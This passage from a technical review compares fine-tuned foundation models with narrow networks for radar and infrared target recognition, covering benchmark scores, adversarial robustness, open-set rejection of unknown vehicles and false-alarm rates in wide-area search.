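The open-answer scores are less reliable than the scores for answers chosen from a list. The models often used names that differed from the official labels, so Ranasinghe and colleagues matched each true class to the word a model used for it most often. A model that consistently called one kind of tank a tractor could apparently earn credit for that answer.

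### The 98% result on radar images

Fine-tuning can bring a vision-language model close to the accuracy of narrow models on known targets. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) adapts LLaVA-NeXT, a general model with more than 7 billion parameters, by training 4.2 million added LoRA weights on 3,112 radar images from MSTAR. The test used 2,778 other MSTAR images and followed the dataset's usual split, in which the depression angle differs by only 2° between training and test images.

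The test's eleven classes were MSTAR's usual ten vehicles and SLICY, a geometric test object. Ramirez and colleagues added classes to make the task harder, but SLICY looks so unlike a vehicle that including it may have made the task easier on average.

The headline accuracy of 98.2% comes from the best of five saved versions of the model, which the team chose by its score on the test images. The five averaged 95.8%, and the lowest scored 92.6%. A second experiment is better evidence because the team scored the final version from each training run without choosing among them. They trained the model three times to write a short caption, such as the vehicle's name and whether it has wheels or tracks, and the three runs averaged 97.7%.

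Smaller networks do at least as well on MSTAR. Shaya's ConvNeXt reached 99.1% on the same split, and A-ConvNet reached 99.6% on an easier, random split. The network Shaya trained from scratch did much worse, so a narrow model needs a good training method to compete. None of these results covers a new background or a large change of angle.

Much of the remaining error involved two vehicles, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. Ramirez and colleagues had converted the images of these two from raw radar files themselves, while the other images came ready-made. They suspect that the model picked up traces of the conversion instead of features of the vehicles.

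*SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, raised the accuracy to 99.2%, but on an easier test that left out the BMP-2 and the BTR-70 and divided the images at random. The model could search a library of labelled radar images and compare a new image with similar known ones. Without the library, the model already scored 99.0%, a difference of about 14 images out of 7,000.

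Adapted general models look more useful when labels are scarce. The Chinese study *面向SAR图像的视觉语言大模型知识迁移方法* adapts CLIP to radar in two stages. After training on a tenth of the labelled images, the adapted model identified 90.4% of targets, while SAR-JEPA, an encoder pretrained only on radar, identified 81.2%. With all the labels, the scores were 99.6% and 96.5%.

### Flexibility and names that were never an option

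Fine-tuning on a fixed set of vehicles made the 7-billion-parameter radar captioning model much less flexible, so that it did the job of a small classifier. When Ramirez and colleagues asked it whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, it almost always output one of its memorised captions. They think the added weights caused this, since the original weights were unchanged.

The final version in the naming experiment also sometimes answered with vehicles that don't exist, such as "D-73" and "DMP-28", an error that a small classifier can't make. A language model writes a name in pieces, and "ZSU-23-4" takes seven. If each piece had a 99.5% chance of being right, the whole name would be right only $0.995^7 \approx 97\%$ of the time. One wrong piece can mix the names of two vehicles, such as the D7 bulldozer and the T-72 tank. Ramirez and colleagues propose giving every vehicle a single piece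 of its own. That would make mixed names much less likely, but each new vehicle would then need new training, which the flexible approach was meant to avoid.

Software can easily catch invented names by comparing each answer with a list of real vehicles. A wrong but real name is harder to catch. In simulated rain, the best-performing model in Ranasinghe and colleagues' study labelled a tank "boat" and described a curved hull and surrounding water in its explanation, although the simulated scenes were of desert. The explanation was fluent and specific, so an operator who read it without seeing the image would have had little reason to doubt it.

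Naming a vehicle correctly did not guarantee correct facts about it. The model with the searchable library identified 99% of the vehicles correctly, but its height estimates for them had an average error of 36%, compared with 20% for random guesses based on how common each vehicle was.

A narrow classifier usually has to choose one of its known classes, so it mislabels unfamiliar vehicles. Offering a vision-language model "novel" as an answer is meant to let it decline to name a vehicle it doesn't recognize. Ranasinghe and colleagues did not report how often the models chose "novel" correctly, so their study can't show whether the models decline when they should. For radar, Chen and colleagues think even the ability of vision-language models to tell similar targets apart has not been tested enough.

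## Finding targets a few pixels wide in infrared images

Vision-language models could name most objects in thermal road scenes, where objects are usually close enough to show their shape. But a distant aircraft, missile or ship may cover only a handful of pixels in an infrared image. It appears as a faint smudge with no texture or markings, and its edges fade into the background. Cloud edges, buildings and sensor noise produce similar spots.

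Researchers call this task infrared small target detection. Most treat it as segmentation, because software can then calculate the target's centre from the marked pixels. The main public datasets are small. IRSTD-1k has 1,001 real images, NUAA-SIRST has 427, and NUDT-SIRST has 1,327 synthetic ones.

### Scoring a nine-pixel target

Suppose a target covers 3 × 3 pixels and a model predicts the right shape one pixel too far to the side. The two squares share six pixels and together cover 12:

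$$\text{IoU} = \frac{6}{9 + 9 - 6} = 0.5$$

If the prediction for a target 3 pixels square is one pixel off diagonally, the IoU is 4/14, or 0.29. A one-pixel sideways error on an object 30 pixels wide gives 0.94. A low IoU on small targets can mean that the model found the target but drew its outline slightly wrong.

Researchers also report the share of targets found and the number of falsely marked pixels per million. The false-alarm rate, by contrast, counts whole inputs. At ten false pixels per million, a 512 × 512 image has about 2.6 false pixels on average, equivalent to one false nine-pixel target every three or four images.

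Some common scores hide false detections. *Rethinking Infrared Small Target Detection* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a prediction with many false detections scored 0.9993 out of 1 on the area under the ROC curve, which plots detections against false positives. The many background pixels hide the errors, as they do when maps are scored by accuracy. The paper proposes a score called HSE, which multiplies the area under the precision-recall curve for pixels by the same area for whole targets.

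### Why general models do poorly unchanged

Narrow networks for this task don't need to be large. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) compares 14 of them, ranging from 0.1 million to 109 million parameters. In one test, the best network had 4.1 million parameters and reached an IoU of 65.0, compared with 60.3 for the smallest and 64.2 for the largest.

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) was trained to outline objects in sharp, textured photographs. *IRSAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes SAM's difficulty with infrared images to noise and clutter that hide the targets, and to blurred edges that lead SAM to fill gaps belonging to the background. *Vision-Centric Representation-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Robust Universal Foreground Segmentation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that large vision models rely heavily on texture, and that fine-tuning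 can increase this reliance.

SAM's encoder also loses fine detail because it turns an image into a 64 × 64 grid of features. Each cell covers 8 × 8 pixels of a 512-pixel-wide image, so a 3 × 3 target fills only about a seventh of one cell. SAM is also a transformer, a type of network whose attention layers tend to smooth the features. This can erase an isolated bright point as if it were noise, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026).

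Xing, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Emerged Prompting for Segment Anything in Multiframe Infrared Small Target Detection*, tested SAM and its video version, SAM2, without any infrared training. They took the prompts from the true target positions, which a detector in use would not have. The table gives IoU out of 100 on two sets of infrared sequences. TEP-SAM is their adaptation of SAM.

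| Model | Input | NUDT-MIRSDT | TSIRMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-Net (narrow) | One image | 44.4 | 46.1 |
| UIU-Net (narrow) | One image | 62.7 | 42.5 |
| LMAFormer (narrow) | Sequence | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| ResUNet+DTUM (narrow) | Sequence | 81.7 | 54.6 |
| SAM2, unadapted, true box as prompt | Sequence | 55.0 | 59.4 |
| TEP-SAM (best version on each dataset) | Sequence | 86.3 | 74.3 |

On NUDT-MIRSDT, unadapted SAM2 scored well below the narrow networks that also used sequences. When prompted with a target's true point instead of a box, it scored 47.1 and falsely marked more than 999 pixels per million. On TSIRMT, however, SAM2 prompted with a true box beat ResUNet+DTUM. SAM2 can therefore follow some small targets once it is given their location, but these tests don't show that it can find them.

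DINOv2 also did poorly. Yu and colleagues attached a plain decoder to its frozen encoder and trained the decoder on the three single-image datasets combined. The IoU was 34.2, or 33.9 when they also retrained the encoder. MSDA-Net, a narrow network with 4.8 million parameters, scored 82.9. With MSDA-Net's decoder, DINOv2 scored 69.1, so the plain decoder accounted for much of the gap, but DINOv2 still scored well below MSDA-Net.

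### The 2024 adaptations of SAM

The first adaptations date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. IRSAM started from MobileSAM, a small version of SAM, and added two components. One combines early, detailed features with later, more abstract ones when the decoder draws the outline. The other removes noise while keeping edges, using an older image-processing method called Perona–Malik diffusion. The method smooths each point with a strength of

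$$g = \frac{1}{1 + |\nabla u|^2 / k^2}$$

where $|\nabla u|$ is how sharply brightness changes at that point and $k$ is a constant. In a flat area $g$ is close to 1, so noise is smoothed away. At an edge where the change is three times $k$, $g$ falls to 0.1 and the edge mostly survives. IRSAM measures the change with a wavelet transform, which separates fine detail from broad variation.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results. The scores are IoU, and the speeds are for a desktop graphics card.

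| Model | Parameters (millions) | Images per second | IRSTD-1k | NUDT-SIRST | NUAA-SIRST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM (narrow) | 0.5 | 565 | 61.0 | 67.1 | 72.3 |
| ISNet (narrow) | 1.1 | 108 | 68.8 | 84.9 | 80.0 |
| UIU-Net (narrow) | 50.5 | 59 | 72.9 | 88.9 | 78.8 |
| Largest SAM, only the decoder retrained | 635 | – | – | – | 71.0 |
| IRSAM | 12.3 | 103 | 73.7 | 92.6 | 80.8 |

The largest SAM scored below ACM, which is over 1,000 times smaller. SAM found slightly more of the targets (97.3% against 96.3%) but falsely marked over four times as many pixels. IRSAM scored highest on all three datasets, though on NUAA-SIRST it beat ISNet by only 0.8 points with 11 times as many parameters.

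*Unleashing the Power of Generic Segmentation Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a large model to train a small one, a technique called distillation. The paper first fine-tuned SAM and several variants directly on infrared images, but these large models overfitted because each dataset has only a few hundred to about a thousand labelled images. Fine-tuned SAM scored 74.1 on NUDT-SIRST, while the narrow DNA-Net scored 89.0.

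The researchers then trained a small network on 1% of SAM's training photographs to reproduce the outlines drawn by Semantic-SAM, a SAM variant whose encoder has 197 million parameters. Afterwards they fine-tuned the small network on infrared images. Its first layer had shrunk images fourfold in each direction, which was too coarse for tiny targets, so they changed it to shrink them twofold for IRSTD-1k and not at all for the other datasets. The final model scored 97.0 on NUDT-SIRST, 74.2 on IRSTD-1k and 79.8 on NUAA-SIRST, where it tied with ISNet.

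These leads are hard to interpret because papers report very different scores for the same narrow networks. The table compares IoU scores on NUDT-SIRST from four papers, including a 2026 paper on LCMamNet, a small narrow network.

| Paper | DNA-Net | UIU-Net | The paper's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, IRSAM | 87.1 | 88.9 | 92.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, distilled model | 89.0 | 92.2 | 97.0 |
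| Yu and colleagues | 95.2 | 94.9 | 96.5 |
| Fan, Hui and Dai (2026), in *LCMamNet* | 80.0 | 75.9 | 95.6 |

UIU-Net's scores vary by 19 points across four papers, although three of them split the images evenly between training and testing. Yu and colleagues retrained every network with the same settings, and both older networks then scored higher than IRSAM had in 2024. Much of IRSAM's lead on this dataset may therefore have come from the competing networks being undertrained. The distilled model's 97.0 is the highest score in the table, but a half-point lead across different papers is weak evidence that it is the better model.

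### Later adaptations

The 2025 side-tuning method by Zhang and colleagues addresses the reliance on texture by training a small network with large filters alongside SAM2's frozen encoder. The large filters take in more of an object's shape at once. Only 4.7 million weights need training, and training takes less memory because the side network is loosely connected to the encoder.

The method improved on SAM2-UNet, an existing adaptation of SAM2, on all 17 datasets tested, which covered six tasks, including infrared small targets and camouflaged objects. These gains fit the texture explanation but don't prove it, since a new side network could help for other reasons. The small number of trained weights is a poor guide to speed in use, because the large encoder still has to process every image.

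TEP-SAM keeps SAM's encoder frozen and trains a second network on neighbouring frames to find spots that move differently from the background. It feeds the resulting features into SAM's encoder and also uses them to generate prompts, so no one has to mark the target. When Xing and colleagues stopped feeding the motion features into the encoder, the IoU on NUDT-MIRSDT fell from 86.2 to 50.3. When they removed the generated prompts instead, it fell only to 84.9.

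General models that answer in text need adaptation too. *IRSTD-Agent* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, a set of search tools. Conventional filters pick out bright spots, and the model zooms in on each one and accepts or rejects it. Without infrared training, the system found 78.1% of the targets in IRSTD-1k, but only 5.8% of its detections were correct.

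Fine-tuning raised the share of detections that were correct to 81.1%, and the model found 75.1% of the targets. Most of the gain came from learning to reject false candidates. When Xi and colleagues left background examples out of the training, only 6.7% of detections were correct. LCMamNet, with 1.2 million parameters, found 93.2% of the targets in the same dataset, though the two papers may count matches differently.

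### A large model used only during training

The method Yu and colleagues published in December 2025 uses a general model to train a narrow one, then removes it. During training, each image takes two routes through the small network. On the first route, the small network's encoder produces features, added layers combine them with features from a frozen DINOv2, and the decoder draws the outline. The second route skips DINOv2 and goes straight from encoder to decoder. Both routes share the same encoder and decoder weights, and training minimizes the sum of their errors:

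$$L = L_{\text{with DINOv2}} + L_{\text{without DINOv2}}$$

The shared weights therefore learn from gradients that DINOv2's features have influenced. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the small network doesn't have to copy DINOv2's output. After training, Yu and colleagues delete DINOv2 and the added layers, so the small network runs exactly as fast as it did without them.

The table shows the effect on four of the eight networks tested, with the three single-image datasets combined. Times are per image on a desktop graphics card.

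| Network | IoU, trained alone | IoU, trained with DINOv2 | IoU, DINOv2 kept in use | Time without DINOv2 | Time with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 62.8 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 22 ms | 82 ms |
| GGL-Net | 81.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 36 ms | 100 ms |
| DNA-Net | 82.6 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 95 ms | 160 ms |
| MSDA-Net | 82.9 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 35 ms | 100 ms |

ACM, the weakest network, gained almost six points of IoU. The stronger networks gained two points or fewer, and DNA-Net gained none. Six of the eight networks found more targets, but five also marked more false pixels. MSDA-Net's false pixels rose from 12.5 to 14.2 per million. For a sensor pointed at empty sky most of the time, that increase could outweigh a small gain in IoU.

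DINOv2 helped more when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images, but mostly when it was kept in use after training. MSDA-Net trained on NUAA-SIRST had a combined HSE score of 45.3 on IRSTD-1k. Using DINOv2 only during training raised this to 49.5, and keeping it in use afterwards raised it to 62.6. With the synthetic training images of NUDT-SIRST, the corresponding scores on IRSTD-1k were 31.1 without DINOv2, 31.4 with it only during training, and 38.2 with it kept in use. MSDA-Net trained on IRSTD-1k itself scored 78.3, so neither way of using DINOv2 came close to making up for training on a different dataset.

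The choice of general model mattered little. When Yu and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with versions of SAM, CLIP, DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder, MSDA-Net's gain in HSE was always between 0.6 and 2.0 points.

### Accuracy, speed and power on small processors

An infrared sensor on a drone or vehicle often has to process images on board, with limited power. Fan and colleagues designed LCMamNet for this and tested it on a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for embedded systems. They compared ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, less precise 16-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit arithmetic with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained networks.

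| Version | mIoU on IRSTD-1k | Time per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 71.3 | 49.9 ms | 20 |
| 16-bit | 71.2 | 47.1 ms | 21 |
| 16-bit with TensorRT | 66.0 | 9.8 ms | 103 |

The first two versions can't keep up with a camera that records 30 frames per second, or one every 33 milliseconds. The TensorRT version can, but it loses five points of mIoU. Fan and colleagues suggest that lower precision and the conversion of the network's operations may both contribute. Lower precision alone reduced mIoU by only 0.1 points, so the conversion is the more likely cause. They measured only mIoU on the Jetson, so the loss could come from worse outlines, missed targets or both. An operator who only needs to know whether a target is present could accept worse outlines but not missed targets.

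Other networks have lost less accuracy in conversion. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes a fruit detector on a related board, the Jetson Orin Nano Super. The same kind of conversion cut the detector's processing time from about 29 to 6.2 milliseconds and its energy use per image by about 65%, from 0.48 to 0.17 joules, with only a small change in accuracy. Fan and colleagues did not measure power, so it is unknown whether LCMamNet would save as much energy.

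*A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment* (Perreault, Ahmad and Czuboka, 2023) describes an infrared detection system developed at the defence company Thales. It uses less than 6 watts and processes up to 20 frames per second, which at that speed is at most 0.3 joules per frame. A conventional algorithm first looks for hot spots that move across three successive frames. A neural network of about 1 megabyte then examines only the small patches around them.

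The developers built the small network by removing 70% of the filters from an existing compact one. On a standard set of photographs, this cut accuracy from 72% to 52%, and distillation from the original network raised it to 68%. The original network was itself a narrow model, so this step didn't need a foundation model.

For people 25 to 300 metres away, the Thales network reached an F1 of 0.96, with false positives on 2% of the patches that contained no target. For people, vehicles and drones together, F1 fell to 0.79, partly because the network confused one kind of target with another. These scores come from image patches, and the team checked the whole system only by watching test videos. If each frame contained one harmless moving hot spot, a 2% error rate at 20 frames per second would produce about 24 false detections a minute. The system also can't detect a parked vehicle from a stationary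 camera, because it detects only movement.

A general model would be much slower on the same kind of hardware. LCMamNet took about 7.5 times as long on the Jetson as on a desktop graphics card. At the same ratio, MSDA-Net with DINOv2 would take about 0.75 seconds per image. This rough estimate suggests why a designer might give up DINOv2's better transfer to new scenes.

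## Decoys, camouflage and other deception

Armed forces hide and fake targets, and recognition software gives them new ways to do it. A decoy is an object built to look like a target, such as an inflatable tank. Camouflage makes a real target harder to find or identify. An adversarial input is an image altered, or a pattern placed in the scene, to make a model fail. An unknown class is a type of object missing from the model's training labels. The first three come from an adversary, but an unknown vehicle may be a civilian one, such as a farm tractor.

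Zhou and colleagues' definition of robustness for radar recognition includes adversarial perturbations and electronic jamming as well as speckle and changes of pose. Speckle doesn't depend on the model, but an adversary can search for the change that most harms a particular model, so the two need different tests.

How well decoys and camouflage work also depends on the sensor. Paint that hides a truck from a colour camera does little in thermal infrared, where an unheated inflatable tank may not look like a real one. The experiments below cover altered images, printed patterns and unknown classes, but not decoys or camouflage netting, so they are only partial evidence of how a model would handle a decoy.

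### Whether broad pretraining adds robustness

The argument for general models is that an encoder pretrained on billions of images has processed many blurred, hazy and badly lit ones, so its features should change less when conditions get worse. Inkawhich cites greater robustness to many kinds of distribution shift as one reason to try such models on radar.

In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested part of this argument on sharp optical images from satellites and aircraft. They altered the images in 12 ways, including haze, motion blur, missing strips of data and rotation, at five levels of severity. The table shows how accurately some of the models identified 30 types of scene.

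| Model | Pretraining | Clean images | Damaged images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSA | Filling in hidden patches | 84.6 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| SatMAE++ | Filling in hidden patches | 91.4 | 67.5 | 23.9 |
| SatMAE | Filling in hidden patches | 72.1 | 59.9 | 12.2 |
| GeoRSCLIP (large) | Matching images and text | 97.4 | 91.8 | 5.6 |
| RemoteCLIP (large) | Matching images and text | 95.5 | 90.3 | 5.1 |
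| VHM | Answers in sentences | 80.6 | 76.7 | 3.9 |

Every model trained with text lost less performance than every model trained by filling in missing image patches. Li and colleagues suggest that matching images with text teaches an encoder the general meaning of a scene, while reconstructing pixels makes it sensitive to local damage. The text-trained models may also benefit from the web images used to train CLIP, and the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

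The text-trained models had a smaller advantage on other tasks. They again lost less performance when labelling every pixel, but the masked model ScaleMAE reached an mIoU of 60.0 on damaged images, against 50.3 for the best text-trained model. The two groups lost similar amounts when detecting objects. All the models in *REOBench* are foundation models, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a narrow model would have lost more.

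### Attacks on narrow models

A model's robustness to haze and blur is weak evidence that it can withstand an attack. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, tested six task-specific models that compare two satellite images of one place and label what changed, such as farmland that became buildings. Random noise lowered the models' F-scores by at most 0.05% on average. Small changes to the images, optimised against each model with full access to its weights, lowered the scores by 85% to 90%.

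The damage can be hard to spot. On one dataset, a model called FoBa still found the changed areas almost as well as before, with an F-score of 60.3 against 61.2. But its score for naming the change fell from 52.0 to 4.3, so an analyst would see a plausible outline with the wrong label. Altering only one of the two images lowered the scores by 53% to 73%.

Being narrow therefore gave no protection against an attacker who had the model, but some protection against one who didn't. When Yu and colleagues altered images to attack one model and tested the other five on them, the F-scores fell by an average of only 4.4%. The largest effects were between BGSNet and CPGNet, which use the same type of encoder. Images altered for CPGNet lowered BGSNet's score by 26.6%, and images altered for BGSNet lowered CPGNet's by 12.8%.

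This is an association among six models that also differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues warn that the low average doesn't prove security, because they didn't try attacks designed to carry over between models.

### One public encoder in many systems

A public encoder makes attacks easier because anyone can download the weights that a mapping service or target recogniser uses and look for weaknesses without access to the finished system. If many systems share the encoder, one weakness may affect them all.

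Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this on overhead images in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*. They trained classifiers for two datasets of aerial scenes on top of four public encoders pretrained on ImageNet photographs, keeping most of each encoder fixed. They then designed small image changes using only the public encoder and 5,000 everyday photographs, without any overhead images or knowledge of the classifiers' task. These changes cut average accuracy from 92% to 18% on one dataset and from 89% to 9% on the other.

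Using a different encoder gave only partial protection. The same changes reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on other encoders by an average of 48 points on the first dataset and 60 on the second. At least four of the six designs shared the same pretraining photographs, which may partly explain why the changes also worked on other encoders. Bai and colleagues did not attack a model trained from scratch, so the study doesn't show how much safer a narrow model would have been. Their encoders are also much older and smaller than DINOv3.

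How much a developer retrains the encoder also matters. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that attacks designed on public encoders transferred poorly to fully fine-tuned models, but that LoRA fine-tuning gave no protection. The tests used ordinary photographs, and the attacks stopped working when the image was resized or flipped. If the result also holds for radar, accuracy alone is a poor guide for choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The two methods gave ordinary DINOv2 nearly the same average accuracy on Inkawhich's ten radar tasks, but LoRA may leave more of the public encoder's weaknesses in place.

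Keeping the rest of a system secret may not help much either if its encoder is public. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) made about 20,000 comparisons on general images. Attacks that used only the public encoder generally worked better than attacks built with limited knowledge of the finished model.

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) describes the Segment Anything (SAM) encoder as a "single-point risk" for the models built on it, and reports attacks on those models that need only the encoder. By this reasoning, TEP-SAM, an infrared detector that keeps SAM's encoder frozen, would share the risk. A small infrared network that used DINOv2 only during training should be less exposed. Both are inferences from the designs and have not been tested in attack experiments.

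Sharing an encoder also allows a weakness to be fixed in one place, whereas hundreds of separately trained narrow models would each need their own repair. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes hardening a released encoder once so that it stays robust across many later tasks without losing accuracy on ordinary images. However, the hardened encoder protects only users who replace the old one.

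All these attacks alter the pixels of a digital image. To use one against a satellite mapping service, an attacker would have to reach the data between the sensor and the model, which is much harder than uploading a picture to a public website. A vehicle's crew can usually change only what the sensor records.

### Printed patterns and familiar ground

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns against a YOLOv3 detector they had fine-tuned to find vehicles from above. They had full knowledge of the detector. In simulation, patterns placed around the vehicle worked best and cut the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5% on average. Outdoors, a pattern on the vehicle itself worked better, which Woo and Lee attribute to the pattern staying visible. It cut the confidence score to roughly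 a fifth to a third of its normal value.

Simulated attacks therefore don't reliably predict which physical attacks will work. The study covers one small detector and no foundation model, so it doesn't show whether small detectors or foundation models resist printed patterns better. A person would probably notice a large pattern on a car roof, but that helps little if software discards images without detections before anyone looks at them.

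Shaya's radar classifiers did badly in new scenes partly because they had learned to use the ground as a clue. An adversary could exploit this without putting any pattern on a vehicle, by parking it on unfamiliar ground. Pretraining on radar images did not remove the weakness.

### Rejecting vehicles of an unknown type

An ordinary classifier cannot label an image "none of these". In Shaya's test, the training data lacked ten vehicle types at one viewing angle but included them at another, so they were not fully unknown. The network mislabeled 26.4% of their images as well-covered types when the two angles were 15° apart, 68.7% at 30° and 89.5% at 45°. It still named 69% to 86% of the well-covered vehicles correctly, so a user who checked only those would have thought it reliable.

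One remedy is to score how well each image fits the known classes and withhold an answer when the score is low. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) presents an add-on of this general kind for existing target-recognition networks. The add-on outperformed many other methods on DSIAC, a military target dataset, so rejecting unknown classes doesn't require a foundation model.

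*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) applied the idea to a pretrained radar encoder, the 11-million-parameter network that later beat DINOv3 with fixed features. The encoder was pretrained on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them showing ships and none showing MSTAR's military vehicles. Inkawhich kept the encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on seven of MSTAR's ten vehicle types. The other three served as "confusers", vehicles that resemble the targets but belong to none of the known types.

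To teach the classifier when to be unsure, Inkawhich reused the unlabelled pretraining images as examples of things outside the seven classes:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{known}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{outlier}}$$

$L_{\text{known}}$ is the usual classification loss on the labelled vehicles. $L_{\text{outlier}}$ is lowest when the classifier gives each of the seven names a probability of one in seven for an outside image. In use, the system gives no name if the highest probability falls below a threshold.

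The table shows how well this score separated known from unknown inputs, measured by AUROC, the chance, in percent, that a random known vehicle scores higher than a random unknown input. An AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Unknown input | 5 labels per type, ordinary training | 5 labels, outlier training | 25 labels, ordinary training | 25 labels, outlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
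| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 64.1 | 67.2 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 40.3 | 87.0 | 52.5 | 87.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 15.5 | 95.8 | 22.2 | 95.8 |

With ordinary training, the classifier was usually more confident about handwritten digits than about the military vehicles it had learned. Outlier training fixed that almost completely but helped much less with the confusers, which matter most in practice. With one label per type, the AUROC for confusers was 56.0 even after outlier training, barely better than chance.

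After training at a depression angle of 17°, known vehicles imaged at 30° scored about as low as the confusers. A threshold strict enough to reject the confusers would also have rejected most of these vehicles, while a looser one would have accepted many confusers. *REOBench* and similar tests measure only whether a model still recognises known classes, so they miss this trade-off.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) found a related problem with a classifier trained on synthetic radar images and tested on inputs ranging from measured radar images to random noise. How unusual an input looked to the detection method did not correlate well with whether the classifier could handle it. Rejecting every unusual input would therefore discard some images that the classifier could have identified correctly.

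The 2023 study also compares the pretrained encoder with narrow networks, but only on accuracy. With five labels for each of the ten MSTAR vehicles, the pretrained encoder with outlier training reached 60.5%, compared with 47.4% for A-ConvNet trained from scratch. With 25 labels per vehicle, the scores were 89.3% and 84.5%. Inkawhich did not test how well the networks trained from scratch rejected confusers, so the study doesn't show whether pretraining helps with rejection. The outlier method does not require a pretrained encoder.

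In 2026, Awais and colleagues ran a similar test on ships with six frozen domain foundation models. They left out cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats in turn, and trained a classifier on the other two types each time. They tried four ways of scoring how unfamiliar an image was, including the distance from its features to the nearest class average. The table gives the best result for each missing type.

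| Missing type | Dataset | Best AUROC | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers | FUSARShip | 87.9 | Prithvi |
| Fishing boats | FUSARShip | 66.3 | SAR-JEPA |
| Cargo ships | FUSARShip | 62.9 | Prithvi |
| Fishing boats | OpenSARShip | 83.7 | ScaleMAE |
| Tankers | OpenSARShip | 58.4 | SARDet-100K |
| Cargo ships | OpenSARShip | 57.9 | DOFA |

These figures are optimistic because each is the best of 24 combinations of encoder and score. A user who doesn't know which type of ship is missing can't choose the right combination in advance. Accuracy on known ships doesn't show which one to choose either. SARDet-100K was the best at naming the known types in every case but the best at spotting the missing type only once. Prithvi, the weakest at naming all three types on both datasets, was the best at spotting missing tankers on FUSARShip. In that test, the classifier's own confidence was worse than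 chance with all six encoders. Awais and colleagues did not include a task-specific network.

A good decoy would probably be harder to reject than these unknown vehicles and ships. After outlier training, Inkawhich's classifier was worst at rejecting the unknowns most similar to the known classes, and decoy makers try to copy a known class as closely as possible. If a decoy produces nearly the same features as a real tank, it will also receive nearly the same score, so no threshold will reliably separate the two.

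## Fielding a general model where errors are costly

Ordinary ground can cause false alarms anywhere, while decoys cause them only where someone has placed one. Suppose software searches a million image tiles, ten of which hold a target. A model that finds 95% of the targets with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises about 1,000 false alarms, so under 1% of its alarms are correct.

If $r$ is the share of targets found, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of tiles that hold a target, the share of alarms that are right is

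$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to the same million tiles.

| Targets found | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 100 | 7.4% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

Finding the last few targets barely changes the share of alarms that are correct, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold raises that share about ninefold. Few comparisons of narrow and general models measure the false-alarm rate, so a model that scores higher on accuracy or overlap could still produce more false alarms in a wide search.

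A person usually checks the alarms, but many of the alarms they confirm can still be false. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of the real targets and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the reviewer confirms nine real targets and ten false alarms. Lowering the rate to 0.01% leaves the nine real targets and only one false alarm. The reviewer's 1% error rate is probably optimistic, because the false alarms are the empty tiles that look most like targets.

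### Methane plumes in tiles and in full scenes

In *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation*, Bue, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested narrow convolutional networks that look for methane leaks in concentration maps made from aircraft and satellite measurements. Plumes cover less than 1% of the pixels, even when the aircraft fly over known emitters. Bright roofs, roads and agricultural plastic can produce false signals as strong as a real plume.

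The F1 was 0.77 on test tiles from three aircraft campaigns. Bue and colleagues then ran three detectors over full aircraft scenes and a fourth over full scenes from EMIT, a NASA instrument in orbit. The counts in the table are of whole plumes, not pixels.

| Instrument | Training objective | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Does the tile hold a plume? | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Aircraft | Which pixels are plume? | 0.18 | 0.77 |
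| Aircraft | Both | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| EMIT | Both | 0.82 | 0.59 |

The best aircraft detector's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.67, ten points below the tile score. The two tests count different things, but the gap is consistent with an example in which a detector finds the one plume in a scene and raises five false alarms. A test with equal numbers of plume and background tiles would miss most of those errors. The full-scene test also used only scenes in which experts could confidently identify every plume, so a detector running on all incoming scenes would probably do worse.

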